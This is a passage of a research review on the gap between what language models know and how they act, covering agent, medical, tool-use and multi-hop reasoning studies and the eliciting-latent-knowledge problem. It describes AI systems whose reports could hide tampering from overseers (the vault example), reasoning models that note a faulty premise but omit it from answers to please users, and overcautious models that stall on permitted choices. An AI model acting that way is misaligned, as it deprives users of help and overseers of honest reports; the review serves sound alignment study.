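The models detected nearly the same share of disruptions, usually within a week, but their costs differed widely. DeepSeek beat the simple rule in most games, but some very bad games made its average negative.

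The separation isn't complete, however. The oracle knows the exact probability that each condition will begin, continue or end, while the models had only a description in words, so some of their shortfall may still come from not knowing these probabilities. A model also counts as noticing a disruption if it names the problem at any point after it began, however late. False alarms don't lower the score, so a model that named all six conditions every week would score 100%.

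In games with long port congestion, the models ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks in which they had correctly named a disruption. These shortages don't show that the models failed to act, because even air freight takes a week to arrive, so a model that has only just noticed a problem can't prevent a shortage that week. Shortages were also more common when the model had noticed the disruption than when it had missed it, probably because severe disruptions are easier to notice.

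The models' written reasons are more informative. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed port congestion but later ordered nothing because it had 104 units on the way. Those units were held up by the same congestion, and the model ended up with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek correctly recognised a canal closure, which lasted two weeks. It then locked in freight prices for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week.

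Gemma worked out which button to press but pressed a different one. Claude did act on its conclusion about what to order, but that conclusion was wrong, even though Claude was right about the port.

### Reading the situation correctly and choosing badly

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* examines this step from facts to action in 17 fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning, and in the reasoning model GPT-6.1. The 19,663 situations came from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. In each, the researchers asked for the next action and separately asked factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked and what the agent was carrying.

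Among the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The systems answered every factual question correctly in 83–94% of situations overall. For all six, this share was lower among wrong actions than overall, so misreading did make errors more likely. The gap between knowing the facts and acting on them is clearer from how often a system chose wrongly after getting every fact right, which was 10–21% of the time.

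Some of those errors may have involved a fact that the researchers didn't ask about. To rule this out, they created 1,200 situations in which the facts fully determine the correct action. Each has four numbered rules, and the system must apply the first one whose condition holds. The history shows which conditions hold, but also contains four irrelevant facts.

Two of the fast systems, JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, answered almost all the questions about the relevant facts correctly. They chose the right action at least 99% of the time when they received a list of facts instead of the history, but about 80% of the time when they received only the history. Adding JEV's own factual answers to the history raised its accuracy from 79% to 97%, and a program that applied the rules to those answers got 99.6%. JEV could find the facts and apply the rules separately, but often failed when it had to do both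 at once.

The errors had several distinct causes:

- JEV skipped a rule that applied and used a later one in about half of its 251 errors. In another 103 it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant.
- Clef was mainly distracted by irrelevant facts. Removing them raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92%.
- In household tasks, JEV often lacked a suitable next goal, such as fetching an object it had already seen. Telling it the relevant facts added 5 points to its accuracy, while telling it the next goal added 16.
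- Gemma 4 31B, even with the facts and the next goal in the prompt, still made errors in household tasks, mostly by applying the right kind of action to the wrong object.

In a customer service example, the researchers changed one detail in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but changed their action in only 22–57% of cases.

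GPT-6.1 did much better when the rules determined the action. It chose correctly 93% of the time, and only 26 of its 86 errors came after it had read all four relevant facts correctly. The 10% error rate after correct reading in the main test also overstates its errors, because the answer key left out some equally good actions. In the three simulated environments, between 34% and 96% of the actions marked as errors after correct reading were optimal. In customer service, many of its errors came from caution. GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer 17% of the time when it was expected to use a tool instead, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed.

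### When caution looks like a gap

Caution also affects medical decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most of them based on treatment guidelines. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the final decision was wrong.

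The gap was largest in cautious models, at 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus and 8.4% for GLM-5. Typically, the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model mentioned the right one but asked for more information instead of choosing it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, 3.1%, but only because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one. It made unsafe or premature commitments on 20.9% of the guideline items, compared with 4.2–7.7% for the seven cautious models, and got the fewest guideline items right.

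A model whose reasoning rarely contains the right step has fewer chances to depart from it. Qwen 3.6-Plus got about 30% of all items right. If its reasoning contained the right step in all of those, its decision departed from the right step in about 23% of the items where its reasoning included that step (9.1 out of 39.1). The same estimate for Gemini, which got about 16% of items right, is 16%. The threefold difference between the two models is much smaller by this measure.

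Mentioning the right treatment among several is also weaker than concluding that it is the right one. Asking for more information may sometimes be correct, too. Zhang and colleagues describe the 920 items with several permitted treatments as a choice between those treatments, but elsewhere count these items among the 84% of guideline items that require the model to ask for more information first, so it is hard to tell how much of the hesitation was a mistake. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the automated verdicts they checked, but they checked whether the decisions were correct, not whether the reasoning contained the right step.

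### Knowing when to use a tool

Models must also decide when to trust their own answers. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small Qwen3 and Llama models on arithmetic and factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They then offered the model a calculator or a search engine.

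The models' decisions didn't match their needs for 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama 3.2 3B needed it but didn't use it on 39%. Using a calculator unnecessarily is a mild error at most, since it takes little effort and guards against mistakes.

Using probes, the researchers found that the models' activations often reflected whether a tool was necessary, and they attribute most of the mismatch to a failure to act on this information. But the models did badly when asked directly whether they needed a tool. For arithmetic, the correlation between their answers and their actual needs was only 0.07 to 0.23. Llama 3.1 8B said it didn't need a search engine for any of the factual questions.

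The models usually acted on the conclusions they stated, though those conclusions were often wrong. Their actions contradicted their answers on 2–20% of the arithmetic problems and 0–36% of the factual questions.

### Can stated probabilities explain decisions?

Whether a decision fits a probability depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A doctor who thinks a dangerous illness is only 20% likely may still treat it, because missing it would be worse than treating a healthy patient. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing how bad the model considers each mistake.

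Researchers described patients to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings. In one conversation they asked how likely the patient was to have a condition, and in another they asked whether the model would diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

The first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability each, then diagnoses the condition in some and rules it out in others. If the 30% reflects all that information, the condition should be equally common in both groups. If it is more common among the diagnosed patients, the model's decisions reflected information that its probabilities left out.

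All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but mostly only a little information was missing. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the mean squared error of the researchers' illness predictions by an average of 5–6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

The second test was whether decisions shift towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed. So the probabilities explain much, but not all, of what the models decide.

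In the first test, the decisions contain useful information that the stated probabilities lack, which is nearly the opposite of Gemma's failure with the buttons. This could happen even if the models weren't holding anything back, because if each reply is a rough reading of the same internal estimate, two replies will predict illness better than one. Yamin and colleagues also point out that passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model believes the probabilities it states, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport them in a consistent way.

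### How large is the gap?

The table compares the studies that count how often an action was wrong or didn't match a need.

| Study | Models | What the model got right | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | Which button to press | It pressed another | 79% of correct calculations |
| Deb and Krishnan | Four models of 2026 | What the disruption was | It ran out of stock | 24–34% of weeks with a correct diagnosis |
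| *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* | Six most accurate systems | All the factual questions | It chose a wrong action | 10–21% of situations with all facts right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine models of 2025 and 2026 | The next step, in its reasoning | Its decision was not correct | 3–9% of all items |
| Cheng and colleagues | Four small models | Nothing required | Its tool use didn't match its needs | 27–54% of arithmetic problems |

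These percentages have different denominators. As a share of all decisions, the gap is 69% for the buttons, 10–17% for the six systems and 3–9% for cancer care. As a share of cases where the model had the right step or facts, the cancer figures for Qwen 3.6-Plus and Gemini rise to roughly 23% and 16%, much closer to the 10–21% for the six systems. The tool-use figure also includes cases where the model didn't know that it needed help, so it doesn't measure the gap alone.

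The studies also differ in how much the model still had to do after reaching the right conclusion. Gemma only had to press the button it had identified, while a model that knows the port is congested still has to work out how much to order, when, and by what route. Under some answer keys, caution or an equally good alternative counts as an error.

The models also differ, and the largest figure comes from the oldest model. Models are best compared within a single test. In the 1,200 situations where rules determined the action, JEV read all the relevant facts correctly but chose the wrong action about 20% of the time, while GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, did so about 2% of the time.

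## Why would a model leave a known fact unused?

A model could leave a fact unused for at least four reasons. It may not recall the fact. It may recall the fact but be unable to combine it with other information unless it writes out the steps. The question may trigger a procedure that doesn't involve the fact, such as judging how well a description fits. Or training may have rewarded something other than using the fact. The remedies differ, and one case can have several causes. For example, GPT-4o ignored the size of Adam's field until Li and Rui made it work through Bayes' rule, and then it recalled the wrong size.

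### When nothing in the question calls for the fact

A model may fail to recall a fact that the question doesn't mention. Asking about enrolment directly prompts the model to recall it, but a question about Adam's personality may not. If failed recall is the problem, mentioning enrolment should improve the judgment.

Recall depends heavily on the cue. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that GPT-4 could predict the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. They also trained small models on invented biographies, and some of these models could give a person's full date of birth but not the year alone. Dates in the biographies were in American order, and the models apparently had to produce the month and day before they could produce the year.

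The stories about Mary and the mouldy crisps also fit this explanation, since reminding models of their own statement that the person was unaware raised their scores on predicting behaviour by about 30 points. But a reminder both brings up the fact and puts it in the prompt, so the model no longer has to retrieve it while working out something else. A model that had already recalled Mary's ignorance but couldn't use it might improve just as much.

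Better evidence comes from the system prompt that told models to consider what each person was aware of. It described the kind of fact that mattered but didn't state the fact itself, so the models still had to work out that Mary couldn't see the mould. The improvement was 57% as large as the reminder's for GPT-4o, 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80% for Llama 3.1 405B. So in many of the stories, the models could find and use the fact once they were told what kind of fact to consider.

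Failed recall can't explain everything, though. The question about Jason states how many computer scientists there are, and GPT-4o still gave that number almost no weight. Saxena and colleagues asked three small models how people's mental states change from one scene to the next. Giving the models a table of the correct mental states left them nothing to recall, but they were only slightly more accurate than when they had to work out the states themselves. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.8% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.3% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B.

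Reminders also did little in the household, customer service and other tasks of *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. Adding a list of factual questions to the prompt, without answers, raised the accuracy of most of the fast systems by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Including a system's own answers added at most another 2.1 points. The systems already knew these facts, and their main problem was the lack of a good next goal.

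### Combining facts without writing them down

Some questions require two facts in sequence. One example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that answers immediately has to find the 86 within its layers and then use it to find radon. With a chain of thought, it can write "86" first and read it back.

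Such questions are useful because they mention both facts. If a model knows Tesla's age and the elements but still answers incorrectly, the error can't be due to something missing from the question. The failed-combination explanation predicts that writing down the first step will help, but that a general reminder to the model to use what it knows won't.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) describes a 2022 test in which Press and colleagues asked the GPT-3 family two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models often answered both single steps correctly but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called the share of such examples the compositionality gap. The gap persisted in the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, and the 2025 study found it again in newer models.

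Small models still often fail to combine two facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-step chains of facts. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 right when asked about either step alone, but only 11 to 14 when asked to combine them. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

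Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can fail at even one operation on one stored fact. They trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could recite birth dates and university subjects almost perfectly. They gave each university subject an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Then they trained the models on example questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. In half of the examples, the answer began with the relevant fact, such as the person's month of birth. The table shows the percentage of questions one model got right when it answered immediately and when it wrote the fact first.

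| Question | Guessing | Answered at once | Wrote the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Anya born in an even-numbered month? | 50.0 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Was Anya born later in the year than Sabrina? | 54.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Is Anya's subject luckier than Sabrina's? | 50.5 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

In the last two rows, the same model had clearly learned both the subjects and their scores, but it couldn't compare two subjects that it hadn't written down. In the first row, the model did learn to sort twelve months into two groups, but it needed examples about 50,000 people. With 10,000, it got 80.3% right when it answered at once. GPT-4 can tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt is even without writing out the sum, so the operation itself isn't the obstacle.

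GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people in 2023. It gave the correct birth dates for the celebrities in one test 99% of the time. But when it had to say, without a chain of thought, which of two celebrities was born first, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% of the time, close to chance, for people born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li think that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples of the older celebrities. The birth dates in that group are also closer together, so a rough sense of when someone lived would be of little use, though it may be enough to compare people born decades apart.

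### Why is the second step so hard?

When a model correctly answers a question that combines two real facts, it is hard to tell whether the model combined them, because it may have read the answer in its training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on facts such as Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training also included the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts.

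On the other 243 couples, the models knew the individual facts and usually answered the combined question correctly with a chain of thought, but all four did no better than guessing without one.

A model may fail to use a fact because it stores facts in the wrong order across its layers, but this is probably not the only reason. The model can look up Hay's birthplace only after it has found Hay, so it has to store the marriage in an earlier layer than the birthplace. A random order would be right about half the time, so if order were the only obstacle, the models should have answered about half of the questions. Llama 3 8B also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced it to learn the marriages in early layers and the birthplaces in later ones.

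Llama 3 8B did beat chance when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. It also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined what it knew. The model can therefore combine facts internally, but usually doesn't.

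Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem is how a model represents Hay. In training, the model learns to produce Hay as an answer about Russ and to recognise Hay as the subject of a question about birthplaces, but the internal pattern it uses for the first may not work for the second. Writing the name down solves this because the model's output then becomes its input. The researchers were surprised that questions relying on one invented fact were so much easier than those relying on two.

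A later experiment may explain this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts, only some of which appeared in two-step combinations. The model learned to answer a new combination if the second fact had appeared as the second step of another combination, even if the first fact had appeared only on its own. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model's accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted.

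The reason seems to be that the lower and upper layers learn different tasks. When the model answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. This training doesn't teach the upper layers to use an intermediate result to look up something else. When the researchers changed the design so that intermediate results passed through the same layers a second time, the model could answer every type of combination.

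This fits the contrast between Scala and Showing. Training data from a large part of the internet probably includes facts about Scala as the second step of many combinations, but Hay's birthplace appeared in training only as a fact on its own.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit with biographies in ordinary English. The small models in the study answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-step questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Adding two-step statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on these two-step questions to as much as 76% for those people, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone else.

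Even when the models scored 76%, they may not have been combining facts much. The statements that helped didn't name the friend, so a model could have learned the friend's birthday as one more fact about Zinedine. Scores on three-step questions stayed near 1%, which also suggests the models hadn't learned a general method.

If large models have the same limitation, base rates should be among the harder facts for them to use. Enrolment figures probably appear in training data mostly as standalone statistics, and seldom as a step in guessing what someone studies.

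### Do newer models still need to write?

Whether a model must write out an intermediate answer to combine facts depends on the facts, and this need is shrinking. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts without writing out the intermediate answer 80% of the time when that answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

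The question about Tesla comes from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026). Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions like this one right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. On three-step questions, the models got 3.9%, 7% and 34%. The Gemini results are slightly less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

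The prompts behind the Claude and Gemini scores counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised the scores. Without the counting, Opus 4 got 17% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%. The counting adds no information about the question, so the facts behind the additional right answers must already have been in the models, which lacked the computation to use them.

Models are much better at combining facts they can recall independently than at using one result to recall the next fact. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of questions correctly when it had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it answered 7.3% correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89.0% and 36.0%. Where the facts are stored also matters, since Opus 4.5 answered every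 two-step and three-step question correctly when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated them.

Judging Adam is more like adding two facts than following a chain, because the size of the field and how well the description fits don't depend on each other. Leading models of 2026 may be able to combine the two without writing out the steps. But the question about Adam doesn't explicitly ask for both facts, as Greenblatt's questions do.

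More recently, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering such questions immediately. GPT-6 Astra does well on some of the published examples and badly on others, while GPT-5.6 Sol does badly on all of them. The examples were chosen to illustrate GPT-6 Astra's limits, so they don't measure the size of the improvement.

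### A different procedure

A model may also be able to recall the fact and combine it with other information, but answer in some other way because of how the question looks. If so, changing the wording should alter the answer even when it adds no information, and the wrong answers should follow a recognisable rule.

Jason's case fits the first prediction, because the word "compute" gave GPT-4o no new facts but brought its answers close to what Bayes' rule requires. Adam's case fits the second, because the models' probability judgments closely followed their own similarity ratings. Llama 3.1 405B's judgments of people like Mary also fit the second prediction, because they were wrong far more often than random guesses would be.

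Li and Rui suggest that a model might acquire two procedures because its training includes many probability exercises with worked solutions. It learns to recognise such exercises and fill in the numbers, but falls back on judging by resemblance when a question lacks the familiar pattern. This would explain why GPT-4o solved the taxi problem but misjudged Adam. It doesn't explain why asking for the "posterior conditional probability", as an exercise would, made so little difference to the model's judgment of Adam. Perhaps recognising the type of problem helps little when the question provides no numbers.

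The effect of "compute" may also have another explanation. The word led GPT-4o to write out its working. GPT-4o may already have been using the right procedure without the word, but failing to combine the base rate with the description internally. One could test this by asking it to compute the probability but reply with only a number. If its answers still changed correctly with the base rate, the word itself would have changed the procedure. If they ignored the base rate again, the improvement would have come from the written steps.

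*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* tests the effect of wording in situations where four numbered rules determine the action. Rewriting what had happened as neutral statements changed the accuracy of JEV, one of the fast systems, by only half a point. Removing irrelevant facts raised it by 7.8 points, and moving the decisive facts to the end raised it by 7.9. The irrelevant facts and the position of the decisive ones therefore led JEV to the wrong action, and the phrasing hardly mattered.

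The explanation that a question triggered the wrong procedure is useful only if it predicts particular answers, because it is easy to give after the fact and almost any effect of wording could count as support. It does predict particular answers for Adam, since one can ask a model for similarity ratings and check whether they match its probabilities. Nobody has established which rule the models follow for Mary.

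### Does preference training teach models to ignore base rates?

Li and Rui also make a conjecture about where the reliance on resemblance comes from. After learning to predict text, a chat model usually goes through preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the chat model then learns to write answers that score highly. The reward model's training minimises this quantity for each pair:

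loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores one point more than the rejected one, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores three points more, σ is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

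Li and Rui point out that this formula does not account for base rates, because each comparison contains one preferred and one rejected answer no matter how common good answers are. It rewards the model for detecting whatever distinguishes the two. They think the model becomes too sensitive to distinguishing features in general, and so judges Adam by the features that set him apart.

They didn't test this, and the argument confuses two base rates. The formula leaves out the share of answers that are good, while the judgment of Adam leaves out the share of students in his field. The answers people compare can include the second base rate. Suppose one answer gives Adam a 10% probability of being in the field because it is small, and another gives 70% because he loves animals. If people prefer the first answer, training with the same formula teaches the model to use base rates, and if they prefer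 the second, it teaches the model to neglect them. The effect depends on which answers people prefer, and comparing answers in pairs doesn't determine that.

A more plausible version of the conjecture is that people neglect base rates and so reward answers that do the same. But a model could have learned to neglect them earlier, from the enormous amount of human writing that describes people by type. Researchers could test this by asking an open model about Jason before and after preference training. If the model already ignores the base rate beforehand, preference training isn't the source. Whatever the source, GPT-4o could still use base rates after its training, since one word was enough to make it use them for Jason.

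### Norms against stereotyping and the wish to please

Training could discourage the use of a fact more directly. Developers train models not to judge people by their group, and a base rate is a fact about a group. This might be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated someone so harshly for saying that a man was more likely than a woman to be the doctor.

A norm against stereotyping doesn't explain Adam, though. The description of a quiet boy who loves animals is itself a stereotype, so a model that avoided stereotypes should have given it less weight and stayed closer to the base rate, but the models did the opposite. The norm also doesn't apply to problems about disease tests or taxis. To test this explanation, one could keep the numbers the same and change the groups from men and women to two kinds of machine. If the norm is the cause, the base-rate neglect should disappear for the machines.

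A tendency to please the user is a good explanation of some failures to object, but not of most failures of judgment. It would lead a model to leave a fact unused when using it would mean refusing a request or pointing out a mistake. The letters about brand-name drugs fit this explanation well, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused to write most of them once the prompt allowed them to. The flawed science questions also fit, though hints closed only part of the gap between what the models knew and what they used. But no user had asked for a high probability for Adam or had a stake in whether Mary paid for the crisps.

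### Missing ability or unused ability?

Saxena and colleagues asked whether models lack some of the reasoning needed to predict what a person will do from what that person knows, or have the knowledge but apply it inconsistently. In the stories about people like Mary, a reminder raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour predictions from 28.9% to 63.2%.

The researchers also tried training a small set of added weights before each question, using one answered question from the same family of stories. They reset the weights after the model answered the new question. This training raised the score to 37.1% without the reminder and to 69.7% with it, so most of the improvement came from the reminder.

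As an alternative to changing the weights, they put the answered question in the prompt as a worked example. Llama's behaviour predictions rose to 66.0%, but its judgments of whether the act was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The same kind of example raised GPT-oss-20B's judgments from 3.1% to 26.8%. The models more likely took different cues from the example about how to answer, since it is hard to see how it could reveal an understanding of reasonableness in one model and hide it in another.

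Improvements like these don't prove that the model had the knowledge all along. One reason is that help can supply part of the solution. Llama may have been unable to work out that Mary's knowledge mattered, and once the prompt has pointed it to what she knows, the remaining question is easy.

A model shown an answered example could also improve by learning to pick the normal action, because the person in these stories is always unaware and always behaves normally. The same doubt applies to training. Training Llama on the stories without answers raised its score across all three types of question only from 51.5% to 51.7%, while training with the answers raised it to 54.2%. The answers clearly helped, but they could have done so either by teaching the model something new or by getting it to use what it already knew.

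The low starting point also makes the improvement look larger. There were two options, so guessing would score 50%, well above Llama's initial 28.9%. If the reminder had only stopped Llama from following a bad rule and left it to guess, that would account for 21 of the 34 points.

A failure to improve also doesn't prove that the ability is missing. On questions about what one person thinks another person thinks, the extra training left Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged at 40.7%, while worked examples raised it to 60.6%. Someone who had tried only the training might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. All three models are small, so the results are weak evidence about leading ones.

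Help that contains no relevant information gives cleaner evidence. Counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4's score from 17% to 31% without indicating which facts to use or what the answers looked like. A reminder that only repeats a model's own earlier answer gives less clean evidence because, although it adds no new fact, it reveals which fact matters.

### What should reasoning models fix?

Reasoning models write before they answer, so they shouldn't have trouble combining facts they have recalled, and this seems to hold. In the situations governed by four rules, GPT-6.1 chose the right action every time when it received a list of the facts, and 92.8% of the time when it had to find them in the history. When it also received its own answers to the factual questions, this rose only to 93.1%, whereas the same help raised JEV's score by nearly 18 points. Most of GPT-6.1's remaining errors were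 misreadings that also appeared in its answers to the factual questions.

Writing out its reasoning should help a model less with recall, because a fact helps only if the model writes it down, and a model can reason at length without doing so. A chain of thought more than halved the share of stored facts that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall reliably, but in those tests the models were asked for the facts. In the stories about hidden information, the model isn't asked what the person knows, and GPT-5 predicted only 64.4% of the behaviour correctly, even though it had all the room it needed to write. More reasoning barely helped o1, and GPT-4o's step-by-step answer about the snake in the toolbox did not address whether the neighbour knew the snake was there.

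Reasoning doesn't necessarily remove a model's tendency to please the user. *RPCBench* found that reasoning models often noted in their chain of thought that a premise was faulty but didn't say so in their answer. These models had recalled the relevant fact and drawn the right conclusion from it, so the omission wasn't caused by a failure to recall facts or combine them.

Neither base-rate study tested the most useful case, which is whether a reasoning model would write down the size of Adam's field without being prompted to. Once it had written that down, it could easily work out his probability. The models that misjudged Adam in 2024 were not reasoning models, and the newer models that Jhang tested were given every number.

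## What does the gap imply for eliciting latent knowledge?

The simplest way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. The knowing-doing gap limits what one can learn this way, because a model may state a fact correctly and still make judgments as if it didn't know it. Some safety researchers worry about the reverse, a model whose behaviour depends on something it doesn't report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation.

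### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and footage from the vault's camera, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part has learned which footage people approve of. The system carries out the actions that it predicts will lead to the footage people would like best.

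Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, but the predictor could foresee it only by working out that something would cover the camera, so in some sense it knows the diamond is gone.

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those: a direct translator, which puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when people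 need a reporter. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

The two reporters might still differ in how their answers relate to each other. Suppose an action leads to tampering 49% of the time and really protects the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't know that the action helps with tampering, and they think each outcome has a 1% chance. A direct translator would report tampering in 49% of cases and a protected diamond in 1%. Whenever the diamond looked safe, a human simulator would consider both explanations equally likely, so it would give each 25% overall. It would also assume that the two almost never occur together, although neither prevents the other.

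Someone who compared many answers could notice this pattern. But Christiano and colleagues sketch how a reporter could learn to disguise it, and they found no remedy that works in every case. In practice, they would train many different reporters and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering.

### Is there always a belief to report?

The vault example assumes that the predictor has reached a conclusion about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list the features of a clear case. One is that some part of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves the model's performance on its task. The predictor meets this condition, since it would predict the wrong footage if no part of its computation tracked the tampering.

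GPT-4o's judgment of Adam, the graduate student, may not meet it. GPT-4o could state that about 3% of students were in his field, and it could rate how well he resembled them. Suppose it held both pieces of information while judging him but never combined them. If Adam's description is four times as likely for a student in that field as for one outside it, the right answer is 11%, but a reporter could not find that answer in the model. A perfect direct translator could report the 3% and the close resemblance. If asked how likely Adam was to be in the field, though, it could only faithfully pass on the model's mistaken estimate, which was as high as 70%.

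In the vault case, the predictor also gives evidence that it has reached a hidden conclusion, because it predicts the footage correctly. GPT-4o could have written everything it wrote about Adam without working out the 11%. Its training may not even have rewarded working it out, since resemblance may predict what people would write about Adam better than Bayes' rule does.

If the model doesn't recall the 3% figure, the figure is stored somewhere in its weights but plays no part in the calculation about Adam. A reporter that reads only that calculation would find neither the 3% nor the 11%.

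In the case of Jason, the professor, GPT-4o formed the right judgment as it wrote out its working, after being asked to "compute" the probability. One could say it already knew the answer in the sense that it could have worked it out. But a reporter that revealed everything the model had already concluded would not have helped, because the model had not yet reached that judgment.

It is also unclear which conclusion would count as the model's belief. GPT-4o's answers about Adam were much lower when it had to estimate each quantity and combine the estimates, but those calculations used a base rate several times too high. Both sets of answers were wrong according to GPT-4o's separate estimate of the field's size.

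This argument limits what elicitation can achieve for some judgments, but it doesn't undermine the worry about the vault. Training a system on real outcomes rewards it for combining whatever information bears on them. The better a system's predictions are, the stronger the evidence that it has done this, and the more there is to elicit.

### Facts that models hold and don't state

Models hold individual facts that they don't state. Burns and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision*. They turned each question into two opposite statements and searched the activations for a pattern that gave the two statements probabilities adding up to 1. The pattern they found could separate true statements from false ones, even though they used no labelled answers to find it.

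The probability that a typical person would accept a statement and the probability that they would accept its opposite also add up to about 1, so the method could find a human simulator instead of the truth. Christiano and colleagues had raised a similar concern about mistaking a neuron that tracks what people think about the diamond for one that tracks the diamond itself.

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe found 40% more knowledge in three small models than the models' outputs revealed, provide more detailed evidence. They scored possible answers by how likely the model was to produce them, how likely it was to call them correct when asked, and by a probe. One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's scores.

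| Possible answer | Right? | Chance of producing it | Chance of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
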